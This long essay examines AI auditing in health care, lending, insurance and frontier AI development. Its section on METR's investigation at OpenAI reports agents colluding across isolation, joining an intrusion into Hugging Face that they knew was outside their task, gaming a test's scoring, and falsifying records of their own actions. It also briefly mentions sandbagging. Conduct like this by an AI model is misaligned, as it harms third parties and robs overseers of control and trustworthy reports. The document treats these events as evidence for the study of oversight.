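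Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* (2026) reports that the Biden administration supported the idea, partly because the FDA lacked the staff to review so many tools. Two senior health officials sat on CHAI's board as non-voting members until July 2024. Republican lawmakers warned the FDA against outsourcing its work to a group in which small companies had no secure place. Investors in start-ups complained that Google, Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, a large hospital group, would gain influence over which rivals could enter the market. In October 2024, CHAI's members were still discussing who would pay for the tests and how the laboratories would disclose conflicts of interest. Companies also had reason to worry about their trade secrets if the laboratories were at academic hospitals.

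CHAI dropped the network in early 2025. Anderson says hospitals turned out to care more about monitoring AI tools already in use. One of the best-funded hospitals in the country had told him it was already spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. CHAI began to recommend companies that help hospitals manage their AI tools, which is useful but doesn't give a buyer an independent test result.

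The Trump administration then turned against CHAI. In October 2025, Jim O'Neill, the deputy health secretary, and Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner, wrote that the health department would not let any private group act as an unofficial regulator and would not "force taxpayers to fund assurance labs". O'Neill also said of CHAI, "they don't speak for us", according to *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition* in Becker's Hospital Review. Anderson replied that CHAI's work was voluntary and did not replace regulation.

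The officials had a point about accountability, because a group whose members sell AI tools has a conflict of interest when it certifies the laboratories that test those tools. But the department could have avoided this by appointing the laboratories itself and barring them from taking money from vendors. Its objection doesn't show that hospitals can do without outside tests.

The case for local testing is a stronger objection to laboratories, because no laboratory can reproduce every hospital's patients and routines. But it is more a reason not to replace local tests with certificates than a reason not to have laboratories. Obermeyer and colleagues found a fault that affected every customer, and expecting each customer to find it separately would have been wasteful.

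Some smaller projects continue. BeeKeeper AI, a company that CHAI works with, lets vendors run heart failure models on records from two medical schools inside a secure system that protects both the patients' data and the vendor's model. The American Heart Association is working on a laboratory for testing models that predict heart disease. Both projects are much narrower than the national network and probably easier to run well, because a laboratory that specialises in one kind of illness can collect suitable data for it.

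The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, issued guidance with CHAI in September 2025 that recommends local validation and monitoring, according to the American Hospital Association's *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance* (2025). In June 2026 it launched a certification based on that guidance. Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026) reports that the programme is voluntary and certifies how a health care organisation governs its use of AI. The certification is therefore not evidence to a patient that any particular tool in the hospital is accurate.

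### What device regulators require

In the United States, the first question is whether a tool is a medical device. In 2016, Congress excluded some software that supports doctors' decisions from that category, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. Broadly, software can fall outside device regulation if it doesn't analyse medical images or signals and the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

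A doctor has little time to do that in an emergency. The FDA therefore still treats software for time-critical decisions as a device, but it hasn't said exactly which decisions are time-critical, according to the law firm Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026). CITI Program, a training organisation, lists sepsis alerts among the agency's examples of devices. Overall, though, the new guidance lets more products reach the market without prior review, according to another law firm, McDermott Will & Schulte, in *FDA loosens the reins* (2026). Some of the tools that most need a local test may therefore be sold without any official test either.

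For AI that does count as a device, the FDA published draft guidance in January 2025 on what makers should submit and how they should manage the product after release. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finishing it a priority for the coming year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

Rules for generative AI, which produces text or images, are further away. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how to evaluate devices that use it, before and after sale. RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports in *GenAI* that the paper drew more than 500 comments with widely varying advice. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create separate rules for models that academic hospitals build and use themselves. He thinks these models should be regulated, but not like commercial devices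 (RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*).

The European Union requires outside checks more often. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs approval from a "notified body", an organisation that a national authority has authorised to assess devices. The check is stricter if a mistake could cause serious harm, and the maker must keep monitoring the product after sale. The AI Act adds duties for many of these devices. But the maker chooses and pays the notified body, which creates the same conflict of interest as in other audits. Approval also covers the whole European market, so a hospital can't use it to work out how many of its own alerts will be right.

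### How often hospitals test their tools

Much therefore depends on hospitals' own evaluations. ASTP (2025), the federal office for health technology, found that 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of those, 82% said they had evaluated it for accuracy, 74% said they had evaluated it for bias, and 79% said they had evaluated or monitored it after they began using it, as Healthcare Dive reports.

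These figures make hospitals' evaluations look more thorough than they are. They include hospitals that evaluated only some of their models, and ASTP found that fewer evaluated all or most of them. The hospitals also reported on their own work, and some may have counted a brief look at the vendor's figures as an evaluation.

The previous year's survey questions were more specifically about tests on a hospital's own patients. Among hospitals that used predictive models in 2023, 61% had tested them locally for accuracy and 44% for bias. The higher figures for 2024 may reflect real progress, but some of the increase could come from the difference in what the surveys counted.

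Hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them locally, according to MedTech Dive. But 79% of the hospitals that used models got at least some of them from their electronic records vendor, such as Epic. Hospitals that only buy their tools know less about how the tools work and need local testing more. Regulators could make this testing easier by requiring vendors to supply a standard test with each tool. The test would run on the hospital's own records and report sensitivity, specificity and the share of alerts that are correct. An outside auditor could then repeat a random sample of the tests, and the pooled results would help hospitals too small to get a clear answer alone.

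## What can an audit establish about lending and insurance models?

Federal regulators have expected American banks to check their own models since 2011, mainly because a bank that misjudges how many borrowers will default can lose a lot of money. Lenders and auditors have developed a separate test for whether a model treats applicants fairly. That test goes further than New York's hiring audits, but part of its legal basis changed in 2026.

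### What banks already check

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7. In April 2026 they and a third banking agency replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Validators examine a model's design and assumptions, compare its predictions with what later happened, and monitor whether its performance declines. The agencies want "effective challenge", which means criticism from experts independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get the model changed. A bank should also validate models it buys, even if the vendor withholds the code. Government examiners can review how the bank manages its models.

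This is more checking than most AI systems get, but it isn't a published third-party audit. The validators may be the bank's own employees, and the public normally sees neither their reports nor the examiners'. The agencies also define model risk by its financial consequences for the bank, so a model that wrongly refuses creditworthy women may pass, especially because refused applicants make no repayments for validators to check.

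The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents. Supervisors won't criticize banks merely for departing from it, but regulators can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

### How a fair-lending audit works

Two federal laws have shaped fair-lending audits: the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers credit of all kinds, and the Fair Housing Act, which covers housing, including mortgages. Both prohibit lenders from deliberately treating people differently because of race, sex or certain other characteristics. An auditor therefore checks whether the model uses any of these characteristics or a close proxy, meaning a variable that is useful solely or largely because it correlates with one of them. Postcode would be a proxy if it predicted default only because it correlated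 with applicants' race.

A model with no proxies can still have a disparate impact. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), a report by the American civil rights law firm Relman Colfax, describes the three-step test for disparate impact.

The auditor first compares approval rates. If a lender approves 340 of 1,000 Black applicants and 400 of 1,000 white applicants, the ratio is 0.34 / 0.40 = 0.85. That would pass the four-fifths rule used in hiring, but Relman Colfax investigates any ratio below 0.90. It argues that a stricter threshold suits automated credit models because modellers can change the inputs and measure the effect fairly precisely. At this stage the auditor does not adjust for applicants' creditworthiness, since even a legitimate measure of it might have a fairer substitute.

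The auditor then asks whether the model serves a legitimate business need. Predicting who will repay usually counts as one, so most credit models that predict repayment with any accuracy will probably pass.

The last step is to search for a less discriminatory alternative, a model that serves the same need with a smaller gap between groups. The auditor removes some variables, changes the training settings, retrains the model, and measures the accuracy and the gap each time. An alternative shouldn't help one group by creating a serious new disadvantage for another, but small side effects are acceptable. In one of Relman Colfax's hypothetical cases, a new model raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 and lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. The firm's thresholds are meant to keep a loss that small from ruling out the new model.

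New York's hiring audits stop after the first step, so an employer can answer a low ratio by saying that the tool picks the best people. A lender would find it harder to defend its model this way if the auditor had built a fairer one that predicted repayment about as well.

### Guessing race from a name and an address

Mortgage lenders record applicants' race, but other lenders usually don't, and federal rules generally stop them from asking. Auditors therefore estimate it, most often with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). For each racial group, the auditor multiplies two numbers: the share of people with the applicant's surname who belong to the group (s), and the share of the group's national population who live in the applicant's area (a). Dividing by the total for all groups gives a probability:

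P(group) = (s × a) / (sum of s × a for all groups)

Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white. Suppose also that the applicant's area is home to 4 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 white Americans. The probability that the applicant is Black is then (0.4 × 4) / (0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1) = 73%. This assumes that, among people of the same race, surnames don't depend on where they live.

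The auditor can count this person as 73% Black and 27% white, which is the proportional method, or assign people to a group only if their probability is at least some cutoff, such as 80%. Either method can give the wrong ratio even if every probability is right. In a hypothetical example, two areas have 100 applicants each. Every applicant in the first area has an 80% chance of being Black and a 20% chance of being white, and in the second the chances are reversed. The table shows what an auditor would find for two lenders if the cutoff is 80%.

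| How the lender decides | True ratio | Proportional method | 80% cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves 30% of Black and 50% of white applicants in both areas | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Approves 30% of everyone in the first area and 50% in the second | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

The proportional method hides much of the first lender's bias because it counts each approved white applicant in the first area as mostly Black. It measures the second lender's bias exactly, while the cutoff method exaggerates it. An auditor who doesn't know anyone's actual race can't tell the two lenders apart. Relman Colfax considered the proportional method's estimates for Native American and multiracial applicants too unreliable, so it did not test for disparate impact on either group.

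### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart runs an online lending platform whose model predicts whether applicants will default or repay early. Partner banks and investors fund most of the loans. The model uses information about applicants' education. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, a campaign group, reported that Upstart charged people more if they had attended colleges that mainly serve minority students. Upstart disputed this. Several senators wrote to the company, and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, also raised concerns.

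That December, Upstart and the two groups agreed on an audit. The agreement, published by the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), required Upstart to hire Relman Colfax as a neutral monitor. Relman Colfax would choose the tests after consulting all three parties. It was thus a commissioned auditor, but the company's critics had a say in its appointment.

The auditor also had unusually good access. It could retrain versions of the model on Upstart's data and run the results through a pricing engine the company supplied. Upstart also supplied the estimates of applicants' race that it used in its own fairness tests. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the last of four public reports, notes that safeguards for confidential information made the work much slower than a company's internal tests or a regulator's confidential ones. The published versions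 leave out many of the figures. The audit didn't cover marketing, so it couldn't show whether Upstart's advertising had discouraged some people from applying.

Before the tests began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores and adjusted how it treated colleges with mostly minority students. Relman Colfax tested only the changed model, so the results neither confirm nor refute the original accusation.

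The auditors found no sign that any single variable was acting as a proxy for race, national origin or sex. Some variables could predict whether an applicant was 62 or older, but there wasn't enough evidence that this was why they were useful to the model. The auditors couldn't rule out that the model had created proxies internally by combining variables.

They did find a gap in approvals. The ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 in both early 2021 and early 2022, and no other tested group fell below that threshold. In a statement quoted in National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*, Upstart called such gaps "an industry-wide challenge" and defended its model as one of the fairest available.

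Black, Hispanic and female applicants also faced somewhat higher interest rates, but the differences were below the auditors' threshold of 0.30 standard deviations. That threshold is fairly lenient. If rates had a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, one group could pay 2 points more than another on average and the auditors would not investigate further.

### How much accuracy may a fairer model cost?

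The auditors found many alternatives and examined two closely. They measured accuracy with Upstart's own error score, which covers both defaults and early repayments. The changes below are relative to the existing model.

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error score | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher, and at least 0.90 |
| Applicants accepting a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
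| Expected profit for banks and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

Upstart would earn more in fees under either model, but its partners, whose money it depends on, would earn less. The profit estimates assume that the existing model's predictions are correct. In the auditors' test on loans from 2017 and early 2018, all three models predicted too many defaults, so the real losses might be smaller.

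Relman Colfax thought Model 2 was probably acceptable, but Upstart updated its system before the auditors finished their analysis, so they could only recommend that it use the same method on later versions. Upstart adopted nearly all their recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold, but rejected their rule for deciding when a fairer model is accurate enough.

Upstart and Relman Colfax both tested models on several batches of loans, but they disagreed about how to compare the results. Suppose the existing model's error scores on five batches are 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120, and a fairer model scores 5 points worse on every batch. Upstart compared the models batch by batch, which would show that the fairer model is consistently worse. Relman Colfax looked at the uncertainty in the existing model's average, which here is 100 with a standard error of about 7. Any model averaging between 93 and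 107 would then count as close enough, including the fairer one at 105.

Upstart's method is better for finding out which model is more accurate, but it doesn't show whether the difference matters. The existing model was built to do well on this score, so almost any alternative will do slightly worse. Relman Colfax warned that lenders who insist on equal accuracy will rarely if ever adopt a fairer model, however carefully they search.

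The auditors' rule has a different flaw. The loss of accuracy it allows depends on how many batches were tested, which shouldn't affect how much loss a lender can accept. For the real model, the auditors allowed a loss of 10 points, based on five batches. They calculated that with the 15 batches Upstart used, the allowance would shrink to about 5 points, though they thought that was probably too narrow. Model 2 would still narrowly pass.

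A limit based on the lender's other decisions would make more sense. Some lenders tolerate a 5% drop in a model's performance before they rebuild it, and they apply the same limit to fairer alternatives. Upstart generally doesn't install a new model unless it improves the error score by at least 1 point, so it would have little reason to reject a fairer model that was half a point worse. It would have a stronger reason to reject Model 2, which was 4.8 points worse.

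Other tests favoured Model 2. It predicted defaults alone about as well as the existing model, which suggests that it wouldn't have led more people to take loans they couldn't repay. In a separate experiment, a fairer model that was 8.9 points worse on loans from the training period was only 0.4 points worse on later loans, but the researchers had used some of the later data to decide which variables to remove, which may have improved that result. Neither test included people whom Upstart had refused. Model 2 looks like a reasonable trade-off on this evidence, but the audit couldn't establish that the law required it, and Relman Colfax knew of no court decision on a comparable case.

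### Testing insurance models

An auditor of car insurance can compare premiums with claims within a year or two. With life insurance, most customers won't die for decades, so an auditor has to rely mainly on approvals and prices.

States handle most insurance regulation in the United States. A 2021 Colorado law prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data, or models that rely on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex and several other characteristics. Colorado first required life insurers to set up controls over these models and report on them, then extended the requirement to car and health insurers in October 2025.

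Colorado's insurance division also drafted a statistical test for life insurers in September 2023. Under the draft, insurers would estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, then compare approval rates and premiums across racial groups, after allowing for age, sex, tobacco use, and the type and size of the policy. If they found a statistically significant gap of at least five percentage points in approvals, or 5% in premiums, they would have to investigate which variables were responsible.

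For products that most applicants get, this test is stricter than the ratios used elsewhere. If an insurer approved 90% of white applicants and 84% of Black applicants, the ratio would be 0.93, which passes both the four-fifths rule and Relman Colfax's threshold, but the six-point gap would trigger an investigation. The insurer would run the test itself, so a third party would still have to check the data and the calculation.

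The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which state regulators coordinate, has been developing a common evaluation tool. The 2025 draft consisted of four sets of questions about how much an insurer uses AI, how it governs that use, which systems carry high risks, and what data they use. The answers can help an examiner decide where to look, but the tool has no pass mark, and an insurer with thorough documentation could still have a discriminatory model.

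### When the law behind the test changes

The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B, the detailed rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Regulators had recognised disparate impact under that act since 1977. A year after an executive order of April 2025, the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B, effective July 21, 2026. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* traces the change to that order. The law firm Husch Blackwell's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, reports that the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed.

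Supporters think the bureau has corrected an overreach. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) praises the rule for bringing enforcement back to the text of the statute. The law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether the courts will agree with the bureau's reading (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*). The courts may soon have to decide, because the National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community organisations sued in October to overturn the rule (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from their lawyers). Their suit was the second against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

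The change leaves much of the audit criterion in place. Lenders still may not discriminate deliberately, so the search for proxies matters as much as before. Mortgage lenders also remain subject to the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in 2015. The change most affects personal loans like those on Upstart's platform, where the federal basis for the three-step test is now in doubt.

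States can still apply their own laws. Smith (2026), in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*, reports that fourteen state attorneys general said in guidance issued in September that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending. New Jersey has its own disparate-impact rule, but Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports that mortgage lenders have challenged it in court because they say it pushes them towards race-conscious decisions. That argument could also threaten the search for fairer models, because Relman Colfax's auditors used estimates of race to choose among models, even though the alternative models didn't use race to score anyone.

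Suppose the auditor finds that the lender with an approval ratio of 0.85 could use an alternative model that raises the ratio to 0.92 and predicts repayment almost as well. In June 2026, a lender that refused to adopt the alternative risked violating Regulation B. By August, the same refusal no longer violated the regulation, even though the lender's model, the applicants and the auditor's figures had not changed. New Jersey might still object to the refusal.

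The legal reasoning in Relman Colfax's reports has aged in this way, though the approval gap and the error scores are as informative as ever. The firm defended its accuracy rule by predicting what a court would accept, based partly on language in Regulation B's official commentary. It also cited a 1997 OCC bulletin on credit scoring, which the agency withdrew when it replaced the model risk guidance (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). The compromise Upstart proposed, a special lending programme with lower rates for disadvantaged applicants, is also less certain now, because the CFPB restricted such programmes in the same rule.

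Lenders also have less reason to agree to an audit like Upstart's. A published gap could still help a state or a private plaintiff sue, while a lender that looks for a fairer model can expect less recognition from federal regulators. Auditors can publish the approval rates, the error in their race estimates and the cost of each alternative model separately from any legal conclusion. If a court later restores the old standard or a state writes a new one, someone could apply it to the same figures without repeating the audit.

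## What can auditors say about a general-purpose model with no fixed use?

An auditor of a lending model knows that the model decides who gets a loan. A general-purpose model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, may summarise a patient's records, rank job applicants and correct a bank's software. Its maker can't foresee most of its uses, so an auditor doesn't know whose approval rates to compare or which outcomes to track.

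Because a general-purpose model has no fixed use, auditors ask questions that apply to any use. They ask whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, whether a thief could copy it, and whether the company followed its own safety rules before releasing it. The answers matter to both a hospital and a bank, but neither can learn from them how well the model will do the particular job it needs done.

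Harmless answers can't prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but enough of them can put a limit on how often attempts to misuse it would succeed. Suppose an auditor makes 1,000 independent attempts to get help with a cyberattack and none succeeds. The highest success rate r that is consistent with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − r)^1000 = 0.05

which gives r ≈ 0.3%. If users then made a million similar requests, as many as 3,000 could succeed. Even this estimate assumes that the auditor's attempts resemble those of real attackers. A hiring auditor can use real applicants, but attackers look for wording that works and then reuse it, so their success rate could be much higher. Some models may also deliberately do badly on a test, which auditors call sandbagging.

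### The scope of a frontier audit

Brundage and colleagues offer the most detailed plan for auditing without a sector. It covers "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available, and focuses on companies that keep their models' weights private. Auditors would examine four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks, weapons and fraud
- behaviour that nobody intended, such as an AI agent permanently deleting important files
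- poor information security, which could let someone steal a model or its users' data
- harm that develops as people use AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm

The plan leaves out slower changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI. Brundage and colleagues checked the list against the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. The list covered all of them except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, and those that did little harm.

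Discrimination is only a small part of this plan. Biased outputs count as unintended behaviour if they are serious enough to risk large-scale harm, so a model could get a good report without anyone calculating an impact ratio. This is defensible in an audit of the developer, since there are no applicants to count yet, but an employer shouldn't read the report as a bias audit.

For each risk, the auditor would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no generally accepted criteria are detailed enough for this yet. They add that checking claims achieves little if the company makes only trivial ones, such as having "thought about safety".

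They want auditors to examine the whole company because a test of one model can easily mislead. The company may have a riskier version that only its staff or one large customer can use. It may change a filter or give the model a new tool after the test. It may also protect its public product well but leave the model's weights exposed on an internal server, where a thief could take them and run the model without safeguards. An auditor would therefore look at the company's models, its computing hardware and the way the company makes decisions. Unexplained heavy use of computing power, for instance, might point to a model the auditor hasn't heard about.

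### Four levels of assurance

A few weeks of testing can't support the same conclusions as years of monitoring, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The table gives an example of what an auditor could claim at each level.

| Level | Duration | Main evidence | Example of a claim | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box tests of one system, some internal documents, the company's statements | "In three weeks we found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new cyberattacks" | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
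| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Some internal access, safety documents, interviews across the company | "We reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules" | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; secret training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring | "There were no undisclosed training runs above the agreed size" | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware |
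| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Hardware checks, surprise inspections, several independent teams | "The company kept to the agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat" | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The levels describe how sure the auditor is of the findings, not how safe the company is. An auditor could reach AAL-3 and report that the safeguards are very poor. A company that advertises an "AAL-2 audit" has not told its customers what the audit found.

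At AAL-1, the auditor mostly takes the company's word for anything outside the tests. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI, although they admit that some other industries wouldn't call it an audit. They suggest AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be practical by the middle of the year, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be possible in 2027 if companies and governments invested soon. AAL-4 borrows from arms control and is meant for uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and China.

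They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. These are small sums for the companies involved, so the shortage of qualified auditors is probably a bigger obstacle than the price.

### Independence with only a few clients

Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. Auditors couldn't sell consulting alongside the audit, and their pay couldn't depend on the result. At AAL-3, someone other than the company would have to fund the audit. For the lower levels, they call for urgent research into alternatives to company funding and want to see progress by the end of 2026.

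Some rules from other fields are hard to apply to such a small industry. Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees. A firm that audited only six frontier developers and earned an equal share of its fees from each would get about 17% from each. It would need other kinds of clients or a looser limit.

People who understand these models have often worked for the companies that build them, and many still own shares. Brundage and colleagues would normally require a waiting period before such people could audit a former employer. If that would exclude too many experts, those affected could work on a narrow technical question under a lead auditor without the same ties. This exception is reasonable if the report discloses it, but a lead auditor who doesn't understand the technical work could end up approving it without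 being able to check it.

Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI, including Apollo Research and METR, a non-profit that tests what advanced models can do. Such organisations would gain work and influence under the plan. This is less of a concern because the paper openly describes what each level would miss.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. The researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that their 91-page analysis came out on the same day in August as OpenAI's 37-page account.

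According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. They covered which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed. Six resembled questions METR had previously proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the other.

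The researchers got useful answers to all their questions. About 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some safeguards switched off for the test. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but took part anyway. They seemed to be trying to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. The test's design contributed to the attack, because many tasks were impossible and agents that couldn't solve theirs honestly looked for ways to cheat.

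The outside researchers learned this by reading parts of about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and private reasoning, and by interviewing nine OpenAI researchers. Nobody could have learned it by testing OpenAI's public products. The original plan was for two days and about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. After the outside researchers pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a much larger set.

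They then checked whether this set was complete. They picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the messages. Any auditor who relies on a company's records could use a similar check.

### What METR could not establish

The agreed scope excluded most of the questions a customer or regulator would ask next. The researchers weren't to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, or whether the company's planned fixes were adequate. They also didn't examine earlier incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether that behaviour was part of a wider pattern. Their findings explain a good deal about one week in July but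 can't show whether something similar is likely to happen again.

The researchers couldn't question the main model either. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it prevented an obvious test of why the agents cooperated. One OpenAI researcher suggested that training had taught them to work with other agents. With access to the model, an investigator could have changed its instructions and seen whether the cooperation stopped.

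Some of the evidence was also unreliable because, in about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had falsified part of the record of its own actions. The cases the researchers found were small and obvious trials, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. Auditors usually worry that the company will falsify its answers, but the system under investigation could alter the evidence even if the company was trying to be honest.

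The three researchers had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that had taken part in the attack. The copies produced well over a thousand pages. One overlooked a large amount of data, another invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and a third described a deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. The researchers checked what they could and saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. Using a model from a different developer would have reduced this risk, but would have meant showing OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor's system.

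OpenAI had the right to redact the published report and used it to limit direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, while the private version contained more than 100. The researchers secured a statement at the front of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers can't see what was removed, but they know the researchers didn't think it changed the result.

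METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. That is within the range Brundage and colleagues estimated for an entire AAL-1 audit. METR also acknowledges that it depends on good relations with AI companies and that it worried about discouraging them from inviting investigators in future. These concerns influenced some decisions about drafting and redactions, though METR stands by its conclusions. Paying auditors from a central fund wouldn't solve this, because METR would still have needed OpenAI's permission to investigate.

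The investigation doesn't fit neatly into the four assurance levels. The researchers saw more of the agents' reasoning than an AAL-1 auditor might, but they had days instead of months and couldn't test the main model at all. They didn't assess whether OpenAI had met a standard, so the company couldn't fail. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the version posted on the forum LessWrong, called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents.

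OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the company hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. METR's researchers also worked on the incident, but they didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope. Their work therefore can't confirm OpenAI's account of how it will prevent another incident.

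### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed an accord with President Trump. It commits them to set up internal controls over their models, have outsiders assess those controls, and have an independent board committee review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no way to enforce it. Basu (2026) sums up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

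The accord set no dates, but in December the companies and the administration agreed on the ones listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. All of this is voluntary, and auditors have no deadline for finishing any work.

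These deadlines are in an awkward order, because a company could hire its auditor a month before it has any standards for the auditor to apply. The standards are also internal, so they could differ widely between companies, and a company that promised less would find it easier to pass. The announced aim of the controls is at least fairly specific. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that they should keep models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways". An auditor could test that by checking whether agents can escape the environments the company runs them in.

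Critics have focused on who the auditors will be. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what counts as independence, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then assess them, or agree to a scope too narrow to cover the main risks. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, also calls for rules, arguing that they would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

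Both writers have a commercial interest in this. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and a rule requiring accreditation could bring the firm clients while excluding small research groups. But the gap she describes is real, and it matters more because the companies choose their own auditors. Desai herself says that assessing AI takes both technical researchers and people experienced in auditing controls. A good rule would let researchers like METR's lead the tests without having to become an accounting firm.

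Other critics doubt that better auditors would be enough. Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who told NPR that reducing the risks requires legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended the accord as "a start". The accord calls for more outside scrutiny than some of these companies had accepted before, but nobody can judge its value until an auditor reports something a company would have preferred to keep private.

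### California, New York and the European Union

Three sets of rules cover frontier developers: California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027; and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Brundage and colleagues compared these rules with the four risks in their own plan.

| Risk | California and New York | EU code | Companies' own policies |
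|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | Partly covered | Covered | Partly covered |
| Unintended behaviour | Partly covered | Covered | Partly covered |
| Information security | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Harm that develops through use | Not covered | Partly covered | Partly covered |

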